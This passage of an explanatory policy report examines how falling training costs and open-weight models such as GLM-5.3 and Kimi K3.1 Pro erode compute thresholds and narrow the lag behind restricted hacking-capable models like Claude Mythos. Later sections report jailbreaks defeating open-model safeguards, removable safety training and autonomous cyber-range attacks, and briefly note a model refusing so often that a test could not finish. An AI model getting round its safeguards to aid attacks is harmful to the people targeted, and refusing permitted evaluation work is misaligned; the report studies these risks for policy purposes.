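| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 10²² FLOP | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model and direct comparison | Mostly pre-training | 6 and 10 times |
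| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement | All training | 10 times (80% range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Direct comparison | Models from 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a capability level that somebody has already reached. Latecomers have an advantage because they know the level can be reached and can train a small model on the answers of a stronger model, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the stronger model.

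A group that wants last year's capabilities can train its own model on answers from a model that already has them, if it can get those answers. It can't do this if the only capable model is inaccessible or nobody has trained one. The fastest rates in the table therefore probably overstate how quickly the computing requirement falls for a capability that no accessible model has yet.

Some of the difference comes from what researchers counted. Ho and his co-authors left out post-training, which has since become much more important. The Epoch AI essay estimates that early reasoning models improved results on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more training compute would have. But newer models also look more efficient than they are, because developers increasingly prepare them for popular tests and because test questions leak into training data.

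#### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones, which may be why small experiments find so little progress. The most important example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, which nearly all current language models use. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and to C^(−b) for a Transformer, with b larger than a. Leaving out constants, the Transformer then needs only C^(a/b) to match the LSTM, so its compute-equivalent gain is

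C / C^(a/b) = C^(1 − a/b),

which grows with C. The Epoch AI essay puts the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the gain by about 2.6.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. At that scale, switching to Transformers cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data better, which also matters more in large runs, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted cuts it by a factor of only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

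The pattern is plausible, but the numbers are uncertain. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the effect of better data themselves.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, regulators can't simply project past rates into the future. They show that the same series of models can appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers. This is because a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the computing budget, even without new inventions. A computing threshold weakens only when new methods improve on today's. Scher's figures are noisy, but they are better evidence of that improvement because they compare recent models with one another.

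### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls r times a year, it reaches 10²⁴ after

ln(100) / ln(r) years.

The table gives the result for several rates. Its last column shows when the requirement would fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount a single H100 could do in a year. This calculation counts only operations, and one chip has too little memory to train a large model.

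| Yearly fall in compute | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until one H100 could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 | 9.8 | 19 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At late-2026 rental prices, a fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would cut the cost of the run from about $207 million to $2.1 million. It would also bring the run down to the draft treaty's ceiling, so any further reduction would make it legal. Cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. If the computing power needed fell threefold a year and performance per dollar kept doubling every two years, the cost would fall a hundredfold in 3.2 years, compared with 4.2 years without cheaper chips.

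The faster rates are hard to believe over long periods. At 10 times a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho is suspicious of this figure because the two models' designs don't differ that much, and thinks better data and growing scale probably explain a lot of the apparent gain. A rate of 60 times a year might describe one year of catching up, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the next five years.

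A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models will soon cover many ordinary products, while missing new models that match the old leaders but need less computing power. Toner's two kinds of target therefore require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator that tracks the leading models has to raise it about fivefold each year, while one that guards against a particular capability has to lower it, by a factor of ten each year if methods improve that fast. At those rates, the two thresholds would be 50 times apart after one year.

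### Why leaders reach new capabilities first

Better methods also help the companies that are already ahead, because they can achieve more with the same budget. Pilz and colleagues call this the "performance effect". They call the fall in the cost of a given performance the "access effect", because it lets more people reach that performance.

Suppose a leading company can use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, a start-up 10²⁴ and an individual 10²², and better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given capability tenfold each year. A model with a new capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with the methods available at the start. The company can train it after one year, the start-up after three and the individual after five. After three years, the company can also train a model that would have taken 10²⁹ FLOP with the original methods.

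In practice the gap may be wider, because leading companies have increased their budgets faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret. If the most valuable improvements work best in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, small developers also gain less from the methods they do learn about.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the most capable general models, so a handful of large developers will probably encounter them first. This is the main reason to think that overseeing a few companies can address the worst risks, "at least for a time". Those companies can test each new model for dangerous skills, warn the government, and use the model to build defences before weaker developers catch up, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos.

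Several things can spoil this advantage. A company may not notice what its model can do until customers have it. It may publish the weights, which lets others skip the training. Some skills also have a ceiling, and latecomers can catch up once they reach it. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds little.

The most serious exception is a capability that favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The leading company's better model would then not protect anyone. They think governments may have to restrict the development or spread of such capabilities in advance.

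### More capability from the same model

Developers and users can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements "non-model gains" because they don't depend on a better underlying model.

One source is extra computation at inference. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and combine them. Using one such technique, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

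Better tools also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Outside developers have since built similar systems. Once somebody knows how to build such a system, the method spreads freely, and a better model can make the same tools more effective.

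Some users also have data that the developer lacks, such as a government's secret information on software flaws or pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Few people hold such data, but those who do could find abilities in a model that the developer never saw in testing.

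A model can stay below a threshold for training compute and still become dangerous when someone runs it for longer or connects it to the right tools, because the threshold covers only training. The extra computation costs money each time, but Scher doubts that the price would deter many criminals and cites a study in which AI-written attacks on software cost about $24 per success. A commenter objected that harder tasks cost much more, and that the price matters for those.

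Extra inference has limits too. It did little for early language models, and Goemans and colleagues say it can replace training only up to a point. They want governments to keep testing models before release, and also to oversee the companies, the systems built on the models and the cloud services that run them. Because extra inference can replace some training, an open-weight model can come closer to a restricted model such as Mythos than the two models' training compute suggests.

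### Training on separate sites

A limit on training compute works only if inspectors can find large training runs. The chips in a run usually have to be close together because they exchange results about once a second, which makes large runs easier to find.

Distributed training loosens this requirement. Groups of chips at different sites each train a copy of the model and combine their results only occasionally, so ordinary networks can carry the traffic. Companies have lawful reasons to want this, since one site may not be able to get enough electricity for a very large run. But a rule that requires owners to register large clusters could miss a run that uses many small ones, even if the run's total compute is far above the legal limit.

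In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could use distributed training to exceed existing and proposed thresholds. Rahman recommends tracking chips and requiring owners to register clusters above set limits on memory as well as speed.

Published runs of this kind are still much smaller than leading ones. The largest that Rahman found produced Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is about half the draft treaty's ceiling, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The model matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

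On this evidence, distributed training is a more immediate problem for low thresholds than for high ones, but better methods would make it more serious. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability tenfold each year, a run of Covenant-72B's size could achieve two years from now what takes about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

### How long controls on compute can last

Lennart Heim does not expect compute governance to work forever, and said in the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris that it "buys us a couple of more years". The interview's introduction includes a guess that within a decade or two people might be able to train on a home computer what then took a specialised supercomputer. Heim was somewhat reassured that the compute behind leading models was doubling every six months, faster than the requirement for a given capability was falling. That doubling rate is fourfold growth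 a year, which is faster than the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress but slower than the later tenfold estimate.

Heim hopes that when controls on compute stop working, governments and large companies will have better AI systems than criminals do, which they can use for defence. He and Wiblin discussed systems that monitor for attacks and respond faster than any human could follow. They found this more terrifying than reassuring but had no better long-term answer.

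Advocates of stricter controls reply that governments can lower the thresholds as methods improve. Barnett says governments must do so if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below the current limit. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² within two years. Under favourable assumptions, the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unregistered could reach the lower ceiling in about a week, so governments would soon have to register much smaller clusters.

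The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline. After corresponding with its authors, Rahman assumed that methods would still improve by about 50% a year under the treaty. At that pace, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 11 years to fall to 10²⁴. That delay would be substantial, but it depends on enforcing the research restrictions, which are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

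Limits on compute might also slow research by themselves. A review by University of Chicago researchers, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by contrast, argues that government restrictions on research alone will probably fail if developers can keep adding chips, because larger runs get more out of methods that everyone already knows.

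Limits on compute would do less to stop improvements that researchers can find with small experiments. Patel and Han's largest training run, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, would take about seven H100 hours and cost about $21 in rent, yet their experiments still revealed large gains from better data. They also cite a suggestion that AI systems could run many such experiments themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that researchers short of compute might get better at small training runs, as academic laboratories do today. These methods would be the most useful to a small group trying to stay below a threshold.

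## How long before others match a restricted capability

Falling training costs suggest how quickly a capability could spread, but another developer still needs chips, engineers and a reason to build the model. Researchers therefore also measure the capability lag directly, as the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it appears in models that others can get. Most compare the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw once released.

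### The lag in hacking skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, first on 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest eight usually take a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which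 was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The attack on one range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

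The lag may be longer on the ranges because a model can have the skill for each step and still fail to complete a long attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the next step was too difficult or the model couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It probably underestimated the open models slightly in both kinds of test, because it didn't make the special effort to get the best out of them that a determined attacker would.

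This method shows when open-weight developers reached the level of late 2025 and early 2026, but not how long they would take to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

### Why estimates range from two months to ten

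Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability into one index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models on that index between January and May 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the best open model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index for hacking alone.

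*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different general index and found a lag of about three months. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a lag measured at release is shorter than one measured later.

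| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, at release | 2 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, as of December 3 | 3 months |

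The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tailor their models to public tests, so the private results probably reflect general ability better, which suggests that the most quoted figures are too low.

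A model with a good general score can also be weak at hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in Raschka's comparison when it came out in July. But British and American government evaluators tested it that month, and NIST, the American standards institute, reported that it failed in all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target machine. The best closed models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

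Converting a score into a lag in months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 152, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. GPT-5, from August 2025, falls within that range, and so does GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The average lag across several models is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

All these comparisons also leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For instance, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind Claude Fable 5, which became publicly available on June 9. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 63 days before that. If Mythos Preview could already match Fable 5's score, Ergo's real lag was about eight months instead of six. Companies may also have had unreleased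 models that were even further ahead.

Followers also keep models private, though usually for less time. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for less than two weeks before it published the weights. The publication date is the relevant one for someone worried about criminals. A government worried about a rival state should instead use the date the rival's developers first have the model, which may be months earlier.

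### When an open model matched Claude Mythos

A competitor's closed model nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had finished it. OpenAI kept control of GPT-5.5, since it could still filter requests and close accounts. But the release shows that a company gains little time by withholding a model if its nearest competitor sells a similar one.

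GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview. Z.ai had trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On August 14, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence that lets anyone use them. In late September, Anthropic's own researchers compared the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that both could build a complete attack on a software flaw without human help, and wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

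Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

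GLM-5.3 is also fairly small, with 320 billion weights according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. Even at 16 bits per weight, the weights take up 640 gigabytes, half of what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep in an unregistered cluster. A treaty with this limit would therefore not cover the servers needed for GLM-5.3, even if it covered those needed for Kimi K3.

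Kimi K3.1 Pro was the clearest match. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, and called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the details. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so.

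The results support putting Kimi, which anyone can download, in the same class as a model that Anthropic still gives only to vetted customers. Kimi was this capable even though Moonshot says it removed hacking data before publishing the weights. Three successes in ten runs don't show that Kimi is better at hacking, because with so few runs its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks also had no human defenders, and AISI says the results don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

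| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | – |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, a closed model with nearly the same hacking skills | 2 weeks |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | 2 months |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview | 5 months |
| November 4 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 | 7 months |

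Kimi K3.1 Pro came five months after Mythos 5, so AISI concludes that the gap of four to seven months has broadly held. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many developers would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first comparable open-weight models arrived a little sooner than that.

### How followers catch up

A follower can do its own research, read what others publish, hire people who have worked for the leader, or train its model on answers from the leader's model. These routes leave different traces, and the leader can block only the last one by controlling access to its model.

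GLM-5.3 is good evidence for the first route, since Z.ai improved its hacking skills through practice. Published work helps everyone, including the leading companies, which can read Moonshot's and DeepSeek's technical reports without publishing their own. Hiring is the hardest route to measure, because an engineer who changes jobs knows what worked at the old company, and outsiders can't see how much of that knowledge the new employer uses.

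American companies complain most about the last route, distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic repeated its accusations against Chinese developers, OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop the practice, and three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) took action. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 owed its progress to copying and credited original changes to the model's design.

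佘 concedes that it looked bad when no Chinese company released a notable flagship model for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences. But 佘 takes the later release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese developers can advance without distillation. The release is evidence that they don't depend on a constant supply of fresh answers, but Moonshot may have used answers collected earlier, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

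Distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests and so badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that a developer could therefore copy Claude's general abilities without its hacking skills. AISI switched off the American models' safeguards, so its tests measured skills that ordinary customers hardly ever see. If this explanation is right, filters protect a company's customers from misuse and also slow its imitators. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with more post-training, matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges less than four months later.

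### Why a moving leader keeps its lead

A follower that learns from the leader may seem bound to overtake it eventually. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a simple model to show why this need not happen. In the model, one country leads in AI and another follows. The follower makes some progress through its own research, at a rate *a*. It also learns from the leader, and this "diffusion" closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap *G* each month. The follower's monthly progress is then

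a + δG.

Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead, because there is a lot to learn, and it fades as the follower gets closer. If the leader advances at a steady rate ν, the gap settles where both move at the same speed:

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

Suppose that the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, that the follower's own research adds 2, and that diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap. The gap then settles at (10 − 2) / 0.133 = 60 points, which is six months of the leader's progress. It returns there from either side:

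| Gap now | Leader gains | Follower gains | Gap after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 34 points |
| 60 points | 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 60 points |
| 90 points | 10 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 86 points |

If the leader doubled its speed to 20 points a month, the gap would grow to 135 points, which is still less than seven months of progress at that speed. This may be why the measured lag has stayed at several months while the models have improved so much. The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern in the market, where the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

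The follower gets past only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, or stops. Even then it takes longer than the six-month lead suggests, because there is less and less to learn. After a halt, the time to catch up is

T* = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

or about 12 months in the example. Six months after the halt, the follower would still be 19 points behind.

In the same example, a government gains more by slowing diffusion than by slowing the follower's own research. Halving diffusion, for instance by protecting secrets better, would double the steady lead to 12 months. Halving the follower's research by denying it chips would increase the lead only to 6.75 months. Chips matter much more once the leader stops. In Gan's full model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the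 leader.

These results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they imply. In the full model, in which AI also speeds up research, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap per month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the simpler version with constant speeds, the share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. The conclusion that secrecy matters more than chips for a moving leader could be wrong if Chinese developers do more of their own research than the scenario assumes.

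Gan focuses mainly on agreements to pause. Both countries' compute would keep growing during a pause, so the longer the pause had lasted, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up. The time needed to catch up would shrink from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and to 5.7 after two, leaving inspectors less time to find the violation. With illustrative values for each side's gains and losses, the agreement holds for about 19 months.

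The model describes only two countries. If the follower publishes its weights, everyone else reaches the follower's level at once, however slow their own research. The steady gap between leader and follower is then also the time before criminals can get a capability the leader has built.

### Safeguards on open models

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Of these precautions, only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and the copy's owner can try to undo that training.

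In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but groups with less stake in the result found much the same in other open models. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in hacking and biology that could serve good or bad purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks either.

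Closed models can also be jailbroken. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Their developers can fix such flaws for every user at once, which Z.ai can't do. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have already used AI, most of it closed, to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive thinks open models may carry a higher risk but wants safety tests for all powerful models. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly cover only closed models so far.

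Z.ai defends its release as fair, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools as much as the few large organisations that Anthropic selects. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

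### Whether a few months are enough

In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September, just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

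The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because the agency blames cheap open models in general and also resold access to closed ones. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos point out that GPT-5.5 had similar hacking skills and that its release caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI notes. That is somewhat reassuring about closed models with filters, but less so about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has been available for only a month.

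Software defenders with staff and money need only a few months, as Mozilla's quick repairs to Firefox showed. Volunteers have repaired much less. Two days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, known patches covered only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and attackers can now search the same code with a comparable tool. A longer delay would have helped these maintainers only if somebody had also paid for the repairs.

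Defenders can at least plan ahead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardest network, on September 3. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will be able to do the same between January and April 2027. According to Martin, the National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. A power company that starts replacing its oldest systems now will probably not finish by then, but it could disconnect the most exposed ones from the internet.

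Governments have far less room for delay with biology than with hacking. AISI warns that its figures apply only to hacking, but SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. If that lag also holds for the most dangerous skills, a government that waits to prepare until a closed model can design a new pathogen will have only a few months to do work that normally takes years.
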